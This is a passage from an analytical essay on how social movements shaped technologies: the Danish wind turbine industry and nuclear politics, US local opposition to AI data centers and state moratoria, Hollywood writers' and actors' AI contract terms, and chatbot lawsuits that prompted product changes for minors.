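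Tvind's mould led to the Vestas turbine over about four years, through a handful of people who knew one another. This is unusually direct evidence that a movement influenced a design. But the movement influenced the blades much more than the layout, which engineers outside the movement also knew about. The Danish government's machines at Nibe had three upwind blades, and the German firm MAN switched to the same arrangement after Growian failed. Without the activists, three upwind blades would quite possibly still have become standard, but later and through larger companies.

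### The California market

Denmark was too small a market to support a large wind turbine industry. In the early 1980s, federal and state tax credits covered half the cost of a wind turbine in California, and the state's regulators made utilities offer fixed-price contracts for the electricity. More than 95% of the world's new turbines went up in California between 1981 and 1985. Gipe and Möllerström count over 4,600 Danish machines among the nearly 11,000 installed in the state during the 1980s, or about 42%. By capacity, the Danish share was about 700 of 1,500 megawatts in 1985, or 47%.

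The Danish turbines were heavy, with about twice as much material per square metre of rotor as most American ones and three times as much as the lightest. Sovacool and Sawin report that American-made turbines began failing in large numbers in the mid-1980s, but they don't give a failure rate. Even with one, turbines of different ages at windier or calmer sites would be hard to compare.

The American company US Windpower installed more turbines in California than any other manufacturer, eventually over 4,000. Its turbines had three blades on the downwind side of the tower, and most were still in service in 2014, although the company collapsed in 1996. A well-run firm could make a different layout last, so the Danish layout was not the only one that could have succeeded. This slightly strengthens the case that it mattered who got to market first.

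America also had self-builders. Terry Mehrkam was making turbines in his backyard in Pennsylvania at about the same time as Riisager, but he had no equivalent of the Gedser turbine to learn from. He didn't add a proper overspeed brake even after several of his turbines spun out of control, and he died trying to stop one. Besides enthusiasm and a workshop, self-builders evidently needed a good model to copy and a way to learn from other people's failures.

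The Danes were also lucky that a dollar bought almost ten kroner at the height of the boom, which made their turbines cheap for Americans. The market collapsed when the federal tax credit ended in 1985, and Bonus was one of the few Danish manufacturers to avoid bankruptcy.

### Subsidies and grid terms

The surviving turbine companies turned back to Denmark, where the state had subsidised buyers since 1979. It at first paid 30% of the cost of an approved turbine, then cut the subsidy as turbines became cheaper, to 10% in 1988, and ended it in 1989. Many buyers were groups of neighbours who each bought a share in a turbine, much as Danish farmers had long owned dairies together.

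Owners also needed a fair price for their electricity. Folketingstidende's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fastlæggelse af retningslinjer for afregningsregler* records that in November 1983 a Social Liberal member of parliament proposed rules on payment and grid connection for turbines owned by their users or by groups. For most of the 1980s, though, owners depended on voluntary agreements with the utilities. After these broke down in 1992, the government surprised most people by taking the owners' side and fixing the price at 85% of what households normally paid for electricity.

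The guaranteed price for wind power was probably the movement's clearest success in changing the terms of adoption. Wind supplied about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990 and between 12% and 15% in 2000, depending on the source. The guaranteed price contributed to this growth because a co-operative could hardly have borrowed money for a turbine without knowing what its electricity would sell for. Turbines were also getting better, and the government had begun to worry about carbon dioxide.

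### When parliament rejected nuclear power

Accounts differ on when Denmark gave up on nuclear power. Graversen writes that it had already done so when the wind programmes began in the late 1970s. The government had put off a decision in 1976, which may explain the confusion, but parliament was still debating a report on reactor safety on 17 May 1984, according to Folketingstidende's *Forhandling om redegørelse vedr. a-kraft i Danmark* (1984).

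Denmark decided against nuclear power on 29 March 1985, a year before the Chernobyl disaster, when parliament voted 79 to 67 to tell the government to plan the country's energy without it. A month later the environment minister reluctantly agreed to release the sites the state had reserved for reactors. In the debate, the minister pointed out that the March resolution ruled out nuclear power only given the knowledge and technology then available (Folketingstidende, 1985).

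B.T.'s *Vismænd* (2026) calls the resolution a ban on building reactors and reports that Denmark's independent economic advisers think reactors would not be economical anyway. Strictly, the resolution was an instruction about planning, and a later parliament could replace it. A member proposed replacing it in Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om, at offentlig energiplanlægning tilrettelægges ud fra* (2022).

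The March 1985 vote can't have caused the design, because Vestas and Bonus had been making their 55 kW turbines for about four years by then, and the California boom was nearly over. The ten years of delay before the vote may have helped more, since a country that had ordered reactors in 1976 would have had less use for wind. The movement didn't cause all of that delay. Karnøe thinks Denmark could well have gone nuclear if the utilities had been able to agree on a type of reactor in the 1960s.

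Wind did not replace the unbuilt reactors for a long time, either. It supplied 0.2% of Danish electricity in 1985, and many power stations had meanwhile switched from oil to coal. For the first decade or so, the main effect of the victory over nuclear power was that Denmark burned coal instead.

### Small improvements or formal science

*Bricolage versus breakthrough* (Garud and Karnøe, 2003) gives the most influential explanation of the Danish success. "Bricolage" means making do with what is at hand. Garud and Karnøe argue that Danish builders, owners, testers and officials each added small improvements, which accumulated into a design that worked. Each improvement also narrowed what the next person was likely to try. Americans wanted a breakthrough and tried to go straight to an advanced machine. Denmark "sought modest yet steady gains", they write in a passage reprinted by IAEE, the energy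 economists' association.

The blade tips fit this pattern. Two small turbines broke, their makers worked out why, and within months other builders could buy the solution. When a one-off machine like Growian failed, trying again took years and a lot of money. Sovacool and Sawin add that an American government laboratory spent three years developing an advanced blade, about as long as Danish engineers took to bring out a whole new turbine.

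Hendry and Harborne (2011), in *Changing the view of wind power development*, reply that this account leaves out what happened later. They argue that practical tinkering never conclusively beat formal research, and that science-based work became important again and decided the industry's long-term success.

Karnøe has warned that learning from failure becomes too expensive as turbines grow. A typical commercial rotor was 15 metres across in the early 1980s and about 160 metres in the early 2020s, and the area it swept grew more than a hundredfold. A small firm could survive breaking a 5-metre blade, but no firm can afford to learn by breaking 80-metre blades. Larger firms took over blade design early on. After storms damaged Økær's 7.5-metre blades in the winter of 1980–81, Vestas began designing its own. Researchers at Risø also developed the Wind Atlas, a method for predicting how much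 wind a site would get.

The two accounts are mostly about different periods. Garud and Karnøe better explain how Denmark got a reliable small turbine by 1981, while Hendry and Harborne better explain how that turbine was developed into a power station. Even the early period involved more science than the word "bricolage" suggests, since Petersen was helping Tvind from the start. The comparison with the United States also can't isolate the effect of the method, because Denmark had the Gedser turbine, many makers of farm machinery, and no aerospace industry to hire.

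### Oil dependence and the comparison with Norway

Denmark might have turned to wind power even without the movement against nuclear power. In the late 1960s its power stations ran almost entirely on imported fossil fuels. The price of oil quadrupled in 1973 and tripled in 1979. The recession left engineering firms with idle workshops, and farm-equipment makers needed something else to sell.

Norway had a windier coast than Denmark and its own campaign against nuclear power, and it had shelved its plans for reactors by the end of the 1970s. But it got nearly all its electricity from hydropower and had found oil in the North Sea, and it did not develop a wind industry like Denmark's. This suggests that an anti-nuclear movement could not create such an industry in a country that didn't need the electricity. The comparison does not isolate the effect of oil dependence, because Norway also lacked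 a Gedser turbine and Denmark's cluster of farm-machinery makers.

Like Denmark, Sweden relied heavily on imported oil and had a strong anti-nuclear movement, but it also had reactors, and its government put its wind money into large prototypes. Sweden did not produce an equivalent of Vestas.

Oil dependence explains why Denmark was looking for other sources of electricity, but not why it chose small wind turbines. The official 1976 energy plan responded to the oil crisis by favouring coal and nuclear power, along with saving energy and using domestic sources. Opponents of nuclear power kept the choice of energy sources open and built political support for wind, while the high price of oil made other people willing to listen. Neither the movement nor the oil price seems likely to have produced the industry alone.

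### What the activists did not get

OOA had promoted the idea of self-sufficient communities in idyllic villages, and for about twenty years the ownership of Danish turbines came fairly close to this. The government tried to restrict ownership to people who lived near the turbines. By Heymann and Nielsen's figures, private individuals still owned more than half of Denmark's wind capacity in 2001, while co-operatives owned about 20% and utilities 10% to 15%, so individual owners were more common than villages sharing a turbine.

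The conditions that had made this possible were already disappearing. The guaranteed price ended in 2000, when Denmark opened its electricity market to competition. The government that took office the next year was sceptical of wind power, and the state's Economic Council published a much-disputed study which found that the country's investment in wind had not been worth the cost. When support returned later in the decade, much of the new construction was of large offshore wind farms, which few groups of neighbours could afford.

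The turbines outgrew local ownership too. A typical turbine produced about 65 kW in the early 1980s and 4,500 kW in the early 2020s. A village workshop could repair most of the early machines' parts. The German company Siemens took over Bonus in 2004. These changes largely fit the pattern of takeover and redesign that Hess described. But the electricity system also changed, because grid operators had to learn to manage thousands of small power stations whose output depended on the weather.

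Some people who live near turbines now campaign against them through a national association of windmill neighbours. On the fortieth anniversary of the 1985 vote, Olesen and colleagues, who belong to two Danish environmental organisations, celebrated Denmark's lack of nuclear power. They also called for local people to own and control far more of the country's renewable energy, so that neighbours could share the income and help decide where turbines go.

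## Local opposition to AI data centers in the United States

AI companies can deliver a model anywhere over the internet, but they train and run it in data centers. These large buildings full of servers need land, a great deal of electricity, often water, and permits from local and state officials. Like wind turbines, they have to be built near someone, which gives neighbours a chance to object. Since about 2024, Americans have used the permit process to fight data centers. They have stopped or delayed many projects and won better terms on some others. But construction was still at record levels in 2026, and there is no sign that the opposition has changed the AI models themselves.

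A developer usually needs a county or town to approve the site, a utility to connect it, and often a state agency to license its generators or water use. If any of them refuses, money may not solve the problem. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) explains that local politics suits opponents particularly well because residents have a better chance of influencing a county board than a state legislature, and companies can't easily lobby hundreds of local governments at once.

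### What opponents object to

Most of the recorded complaints are about local problems. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by their stance on data centers. Posts against outnumbered posts in favour by 2.6 to 1. Among the opponents' arguments, 42.8% concerned scarce resources such as water and power, and 34.2% concerned secrecy and the way developers and officials chose sites. Political opposition to data centers made up 13%, and the accountability of politicians and companies 8%.

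The study probably overstates both the opposition and the share of it that concerns resources, because it counted any post that raised worries about water, electricity, costs or health as opposed. Still, none of the four groups is an objection to AI itself, although the two political ones may include such objections. In a Pew survey that Koyama and colleagues cite, 39% of Americans said data centers were bad for the environment, 38% said they raised household energy costs, and 30% said they made life worse for people nearby.

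Opposition seems to have grown quickly. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) cites a national poll by the news site Heatmap in which 44% supported data centers, slightly more than opposed them. By May 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed building them in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited in Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. Some of that difference may come from the questions asked, since people often accept something in general but object to having it nearby.

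Some opponents reject the industry as a whole. The environmental group Food & Water Watch, in *One-Year Data Center Moratorium is Prudent Response to AI Industry Assault* (2026), asked whether data centers could ever operate responsibly, rather than how. But the group's public case still rests mainly on electricity bills, water and air quality. None of these figures measures how many people would still object if a data center were quiet, used little water and paid all its own costs.

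### Blocked, delayed or moved

The most widely quoted counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects between January and March, worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives 45 projects worth $68 billion.

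These totals combine rejected and delayed projects, so a $2 billion project adds $2 billion whether a county rejects it outright or it merely opens late. Data Center Watch's free summary doesn't separate the two or give the minimum delay that counts. The group sells the project-level data, which gives it some interest in making opposition look important. The 45 projects were more than half of the large developments it began tracking that quarter. That doesn't mean opponents hold up half of all data centers, because a group that studies opposition probably hears about contested projects first.

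A second count, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, is much lower. Its analyst Maya Barkin examined the projects in areas with local moratoria (temporary legal halts to new permits or projects), where about 21 gigawatts (GW) of capacity was planned. She expected only three projects, totaling 2.3 GW, to be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That is about 6% of the 38 GW due to open in 2027. Most of the 300 or more moratoria did not cover the project's site, did not cover the permit the developer still needed, or came at a time when they made no difference.

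Barkin's figure excludes a statewide freeze in Texas. It also covers only moratoria, so it leaves out projects that a council voted down, which Data Center Watch presumably includes. Opponents have therefore probably disrupted more than 2.3 GW, but $198 billion in six months is a poor measure of how much computing capacity they have prevented.

Construction kept growing in the meantime. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, October 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, put capacity under construction at 60 GW worldwide. It reported that the largest American cloud companies had never started so much construction, and forecast that more than 50 GW would open in 2027, about as much as the whole world had built up to 2024. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors in the industry, but it tracks large buildings site by site, which would make the data hard to fabricate.

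Many projects would have been late even without protesters. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, lists shortages of equipment and labour alongside slow permits. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the popular claim that half of the American capacity planned for 2026 would be late or cancelled to a news story about Chinese electrical parts, not to local opposition. If a developer has to wait a year for a transformer, a six-month zoning fight in the same year may not delay the project any further.

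Neither count shows how many of the blocked projects moved elsewhere. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* says the money relocates. Iceotope sells cooling equipment and has no figures for where particular projects went, but the claim is plausible because a company that needs computing power can look for another county.

Some towns evidently adopt moratoria because they expect data center proposals nearby to spread to them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium because developers had approached surrounding towns. Moratoria like these block no existing project, which helps explain why so many have had little measurable effect. They may still discourage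 new proposals, but neither count would include that effect.

### New York's moratorium

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium of its own. Campaigners had asked for three years. The legislature's one-year bill was a compromise, as the Assembly's speaker told WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). It passed both houses on 4 June 2026. On 14 July, before the bill had reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order. The law firm DLA Piper compares the two in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026):

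| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data center | Over 20 MW | 50 MW or more |
| What stops | New permits for large data centers | Discretionary permits from the state's environmental department |
| For how long | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental review |
| Projects already under way | Exempt if construction has begun | Exempt if the department had already accepted the application as complete |
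| Costs and community benefits | Sets obligations in law | Tells agencies to develop proposals |

A 50 MW data center running at full power uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes. The order does not affect town and county permits, so developers can keep seeking local approval during the pause. Projects that need no discretionary permit from the environmental department can go ahead. A permit is discretionary if officials can decide whether to grant it, rather than having to approve anyone who meets fixed rules.

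Both measures exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, as well as the state's Empire AI research consortium. The order's exemption also covers quantum computing and biomedical research, according to MeriTalk SLG. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but Foley & Lardner (2026), another law firm, points out that the order has no fixed deadline, so a late review would extend the moratorium.

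The campaign very likely caused the order, or at least its timing. Hochul had said that municipalities should decide, but she changed course within weeks of the legislature's vote, while running for re-election. The state also had its own reasons to act. As of May, data centers asking to join its grid needed nearly 12 GW, more than 8 GW of which had entered the queue in 2025. The state would probably have done some sort of review anyway, perhaps without halting permits.

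The order matters more as a precedent than for the capacity it delays. Inside Climate News reported that New York had four hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, and 39 applications pending. Nobody knows how many of those would have been built. The New York and New Jersey market had 657 MW in operation at the end of 2025, while Virginia had 11,275 MW, about 17 times as much.

The legislature's bill had not yet reached Hochul on 2 December, when supporters rallied to ask her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). If she signs it, the law will require the state to do much of what her order only asks agencies to consider.

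### Other states and the midterm elections

Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium in April 2026, before New York acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a locally backed development at a former paper mill in the town of Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid connections for data centers in August and ordered an audit of the queue. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits, which Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*, called the latest of several escalating steps before the November election. Two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered the pause, as Baddour (2026) reported in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers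 After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*. Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and two weeks later regulators were processing environmental permits again, after a freeze of about eight weeks (Foxhall (2026), *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*).

The Texas freeze may return. Abbott's successor, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and the legislature's regular session runs from January to the end of May 2027. Oregon's freeze is already longer than the Texas one. The state had already banned data centers from using state land, and in October Governor Tina Kotek extended the ban to air and water-discharge permits, until July 2027.

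Most of the restrictions are still local, and most are pauses while officials write rules. They range from six months in Harpersville to a moratorium through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited the water supply although nobody had proposed a data center. Some places have chosen the mildest option available. In the autumn, Memphis, already a center of AI construction, chose a short pause over a full year, according to Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

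Voters opposed data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local measures on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio, and all but one went in favour of restrictions or bans. Four Ohio towns banned data centers above 25 MW, and five banned them altogether. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already strong, so the results probably overstate national opposition, though not by much if Gallup is right.

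The effect on races between candidates is harder to see. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". But Hinojosa and Abbott had both backed a pause by election day, so we can't infer much from Abbott's defeat about how Texans voted on the issue. In September, Data Center Watch saw only limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decided elections. Candidates still behaved as if their position might decide their race. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, found that of 20 nominees for governor in ten states, nine wanted a pause and the other 11 wanted conditions, with each party split about evenly between the two.

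### Power, cooling and who pays

Data centers are changing in ways that opponents have asked for, but the companies often had other reasons. The largest change is on-site power. By SemiAnalysis's count, AI developers had placed firm orders for 75 GW of generating equipment to run at their own sites, about 20 GW of it in the second quarter of 2026. Developers seem to want their own generators mainly because they don't have to wait for the grid. On-site power also addresses complaints about strain on the grid, but it creates a new complaint because many of the generators burn gas. Gas generators need air permits, so Abbott's September order applied to projects that had hoped to avoid the queue for a grid connection.

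Opponents more plausibly helped to change how data centers are cooled. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating fresh water. A closed-loop system recirculates the same liquid and uses far less water, though it usually needs more electricity. Operators now promote these systems in places where residents worry about water, but it is unclear how many would have installed them anyway. The concession does not always win approval. Iceotope, which would benefit if it did, says that communities still reject plans with closed-loop cooling and noise limits.

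The dispute over electricity bills is about who pays for new power lines and plants. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on lines for a data center and spreads the cost over a million customers. Each customer pays $500, even if the data center closes early or never opens. New York's proposed law would set separate electricity rates for data centers above 20 MW. Hochul's order asks regulators to consider making operators pay for grid upgrades in advance and contribute to an insurance pool. Barkin and colleagues expected developers to end up paying these costs anyway, so the movement may have sped up the change more than it caused it.

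Secrecy was the opponents' second-largest complaint in the Reddit study. Developers often made local officials sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents learned of projects late. Amazon Web Services has dropped these agreements for its data centers, and Google has started to do the same. It's hard to think of a commercial reason for this other than the opposition, though it was a fairly small concession.

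New York's bill would raise developers' costs by requiring large data centers to fund programmes in the places that host them and builders to pay the locally prevailing wage. These rules cover construction work and do nothing for people whose employers use AI. Hochul's order only creates a framework to help towns negotiate for similar benefits, including local hiring and agreements with unions, and a town that badly wants the tax revenue may not negotiate hard.

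### The case against moratoria

Building unions are among the strongest opponents of moratoria. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said that New York's pause only "kills good-paying union jobs". Supporters of data centers also point to investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. These benefits are real, but most of the jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished. Residents in earlier interview studies, cited by Koyama and colleagues, doubted that the permanent jobs were significant. States also give up some tax revenue through exemptions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, quotes an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers was heading towards $3.3 billion.

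The industry also argues that a local ban achieves nothing because the data center will be built somewhere else. This is hard to reconcile with warnings that moratoria will hold back American AI. When a project moves, the town loses the jobs and tax revenue, but the number of data centers nationally stays the same. A ban does slow the industry if projects can't move, and some supporters of bans want that. The relocation argument is strongest against a ban in a single county and weakens as more states adopt bans.

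There is also a case for setting rules without pausing permits. An official at the Environmental Defense Fund, which welcomed Hochul's order as a first step, argued for statewide standards, saying that separate rules in every municipality could shift the problem from one place to the next. A company can meet a standard by paying for a substation or changing its cooling, but if permits are paused it can only wait or leave.

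### Whether any of this has changed AI

So far the opposition has affected where companies build, when, and at what cost. I can find no case in which it changed what a model was trained to do. The rules could hardly have done so, because they apply to land, water and electricity use. A 60 MW building in New York falls under Hochul's order whether its servers train a frontier model or store photographs. Opponents have had no occasion to bargain over the models, which separate campaigns address. Meanwhile, the very large sites in Texas, Indiana and Georgia opened and, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, produced models including GPT-6.

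The opposition could still affect how much computing power AI companies have, and therefore how fast they improve their models. It is mostly too late to change what gets built for 2027, since about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the 20 largest states was already under construction by November. But Barkin and colleagues expected the United States to add 62 GW in 2028, and builders had not started on most of it. Texas accounted for nearly 30% of that total. They estimated that a freeze there lasting until new laws took effect in late summer would delay projects by close to a year. Such a delay has become less likely since permitting resumed in November, unless Hinojosa stops it again.

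Even a long freeze on data center construction might slow AI less than one would expect from the gigawatts left unbuilt. SemiAnalysis thinks that memory and processor chips could become the tightest constraint in 2027 or 2028, in which case some of the delayed buildings would have stood partly empty anyway.

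## AI terms in Hollywood contracts and limits on chatbots for children

Hollywood's unions, and parents who blame chatbots for harming their children, have campaigned over AI systems themselves, while opponents of data centers bargained over land, water and electricity. Most of the unions and parents wanted to limit how companies use AI or offer it to the public, not to halt its development. The unions won binding contract terms from the studios, and several chatbot companies changed their products after lawsuits or bad publicity. The unions won much less on the use of their members' work to train AI, and nobody has shown that the contract terms saved jobs.

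### The writers' contract of 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days in 2023. It had asked the studios to agree that AI could not write or rewrite scripts, that AI text could not count as source material, and that nobody could train AI on its members' scripts. The studios at first rejected all three terms and offered annual meetings about technology.

The writers worried about losing their jobs, and also that a studio could generate a draft with AI and hire a writer only to revise it. Revision pays substantially less than an original script (*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, 2023).

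The AI clause in the 2023 Hollywood writers' agreement prevents studios from using an AI draft to reduce a writer's pay or credit. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces the clause in full. Under the clause, AI can't be a "writer" because it isn't a person, and its output isn't "literary material". If a studio gives a writer an unpublished AI screenplay to rewrite, it must disclose that AI produced it and pay at least the minimum for a new screenplay, plus the extra fee for starting without assigned material. The AI draft can't reduce the writer's credit or count against the writer's claim to "separated rights", which give the originator of a story a stake in uses such as sequels. If a second writer then revises the first writer's version, the studio can pay the ordinary rewrite minimum.

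Writers may use AI if the company agrees, and the result still counts as their work. The company can't make them use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require them to use a program that checks for plagiarism. The studios also agreed to meet at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it.

The WGA clause removes most of what a studio would save on a writer's fee by starting from an AI draft. It does not expressly forbid a studio to film an AI script without hiring a writer, although the studios promised not to publish or exploit AI material to evade the payment rules. The WGA's summary, which begins "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", makes the clause sound more like a ban than it is.

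On training AI with scripts, the guild won only an acknowledgement that it could still argue that the contract or the law prohibits the practice. Its position was weak because the companies usually own the scripts' copyright.

### Consent and pay for actors' replicas

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023. According to the Authors Guild, the studios wanted to scan background actors for half a day's pay and then use the digital replicas for any purpose. The studios disputed the union's account and said they would use a replica only in the production that had hired the actor.

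Under the agreement that ended the strike, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notice at hiring if that is later. The actor must separately sign a consent that describes the intended use in reasonable detail, and the producer needs new consent before using the replica in another project. The actor usually gets paid for that further use too. A producer can't use a background actor's replica to avoid hiring that person for the days the work would have taken.

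Actors have less control over whether a producer makes the replica. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* acknowledges that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a scan, and that the employer owns the resulting replica. Producers already required scans before the contract, sometimes by putting the consent in the fine print. The contract gave actors clear notice and control over later uses, but not a practical right to refuse the scan and keep the job.

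The 2023 contract protected actors even less against wholly invented performers. A producer who wanted to use an AI-generated character that did not resemble a real actor or use one's voice only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

SAG-AFTRA did not get a ban on AI training either. It told members that the issue was still before the courts and that no other Hollywood guild had won such a ban. It also pointed out that federal labor law requires employers to bargain only over wages, hours and working conditions, and that it was unclear whether some uses of AI fell into those categories.

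### What changed in 2026

Both unions renewed their contracts in 2026 without a strike. Writers approved theirs on 24 April, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and actors ratified theirs in June. Screen Daily reports that 91.4% of the actors who voted were in favour, on a turnout of 19.3%. Both contracts last four years instead of the usual three, a long time to keep the same AI terms when the technology is changing this fast.

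The writers gained little control over the use of their work to train AI. Under the WGA's new agreement, a company must notify the guild if it sells an outside firm a licence to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on writers' work. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". It can't veto the deal, and writers have no guaranteed share of the money. A studio doesn't have to notify the guild if it trains its own model. The requirement also seems to exclude models that an outside firm builds for a studio's private use, such as the one Lionsgate commissioned from the AI company Runway in 2024.

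The Writers Guild of America has also pursued the issue in court, joining two briefs in October 2026 that supported The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI (WGA, *Know Your Rights*, 2026).

The actors got more detailed changes. The table draws on the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) and the union's earlier guidance:

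| Issue | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from film footage, without a scan | Protection not explicit | Same protection as other employment-based replicas |
| Pay for a replica the producer did not create | Freely negotiated | At least the day rate, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Using a replica to dub an actor into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
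| Using a replica during a strike | Allowed if the actor had already consented to that use | Banned where the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work |
| Storing replicas | No specific rule | Limited access and reasonable security |
| Selling performances for AI training | No notice required | Notice and discussion, much as for writers |

Two of the changes closed gaps that SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) had described to members: the contract had no storage rule, and consent given before a strike would remain valid during it.

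The biggest dispute in 2026 was over AI-generated performers. Fortune (2026) reported that SAG-AFTRA wanted a fee to make them as expensive as real actors, which it called the "Tilly tax" after the AI character Tilly Norwood. Studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* said the studios would not consider the fee while their use of such performers was still hypothetical.

The studios instead agreed that they do not intend to give a human role to an invented performer unless doing so adds "significant additional value", including over using a replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define the phrase. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will discourage producers.

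Arbitration could cost a producer more than the Tilly tax would have, but a producer who wins might pay nothing. The tax would have been much simpler to enforce, because everyone would have known the price in advance.

### Compliance and jobs since the strikes

The studios seem to have complied with the writers' contract so far, at least in their open uses of AI. In 2025 the guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the WGA had met each of the major studios individually and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on AI-generated material. This is useful evidence because the guild had good reason to publicise a breach. But the guild might not detect an executive who privately used AI to develop a story idea, because the disclosure rule applies when a company gives AI material to a writer.

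Video games have a separate contract, and the dispute over them was more public. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a labor charge against Llama Productions over an AI version of Darth Vader's voice in Fortnite. The union accepted that an actor's estate has the right to license a voice, but complained that the company had replaced the work of other voice actors without notice or bargaining. Consent therefore doesn't settle every dispute over a replica, because one performer can agree to something that takes work from another.

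Jobs have become scarcer since 2023, but AI is not the obvious cause. The WGA's summary of the 2026 deal says a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs. By the guild's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% between the 2022–23 and 2023–24 seasons. Studios were cutting back after the streaming boom, and the strikes had interrupted production. The AI clauses didn't prevent this loss of work and were not designed to. They may have prevented further losses, but the absence of openly AI-written scripts could also mean that studios didn't yet find such scripts good enough, or worried that they couldn't copyright them.

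### Producers outside the contracts

The contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and SAG-AFTRA cited this limit as a reason not to seek a complete ban. A foreign producer that hasn't signed can still make a film with AI-generated actors and sell it to American viewers. A London company created one such actor, Tilly Norwood.

This resembles the problem that Nottingham's stocking-makers faced in 1811, when hosiers who kept to an agreed price could lose business to those who did not. Hollywood's unions are better placed because the studios bargain through a single body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, and still need union writers and actors for most of their work. That advantage will shrink if companies can make popular films without union writers and actors.

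A law can reach some of the employers that a union contract misses. California's AB 2602, which SAG-AFTRA backed, took effect in 2025 and covers non-union work too. It voids a contract term that lets a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, if the term doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union representing them. The law doesn't stop a performer who has a lawyer from signing away the rights to a replica, and it doesn't cover invented characters that copy no real person.

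### Lawsuits and changes to chatbots

Parents of children who used chatbots could sue, though they had no union contract to negotiate. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, blaming it for his death. More families sued Character.AI over the next year. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California who had also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

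The main product changes came in this order:

| Date | Product | Change | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI | Announced stricter content limits for minors, clearer reminders that characters aren't people, and a notice after an hour of use | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers | Garcia's lawsuit, then one by two Texas families |
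| March 2025 | Character.AI | Offered parents a weekly email on time spent and characters used | The lawsuits, and a promise of parental controls |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT | Let parents link accounts, set quiet hours, turn off some features and receive alerts about acute distress | The Raine lawsuit, a month earlier |
| November 2025 | Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for users under 18 | More lawsuits, news reports, regulators' questions and a new California law |
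| January 2026 | Meta | Suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters | Critical reporting from August 2025, then a federal inquiry |

The first changes at Character.AI followed a lawsuit and the publicity around it, not a law. But the timing can exaggerate the lawsuit's effect. A company can't design a feature in a day, so Character.AI must already have been working on some of its October changes when Garcia sued. It said in December that it had spent the previous month developing the separate model for teenagers, so that work began after Garcia sued but before the Texas families did. The lawsuits probably sped up some changes, prompted others, and gave the company a reason to announce them all quickly.

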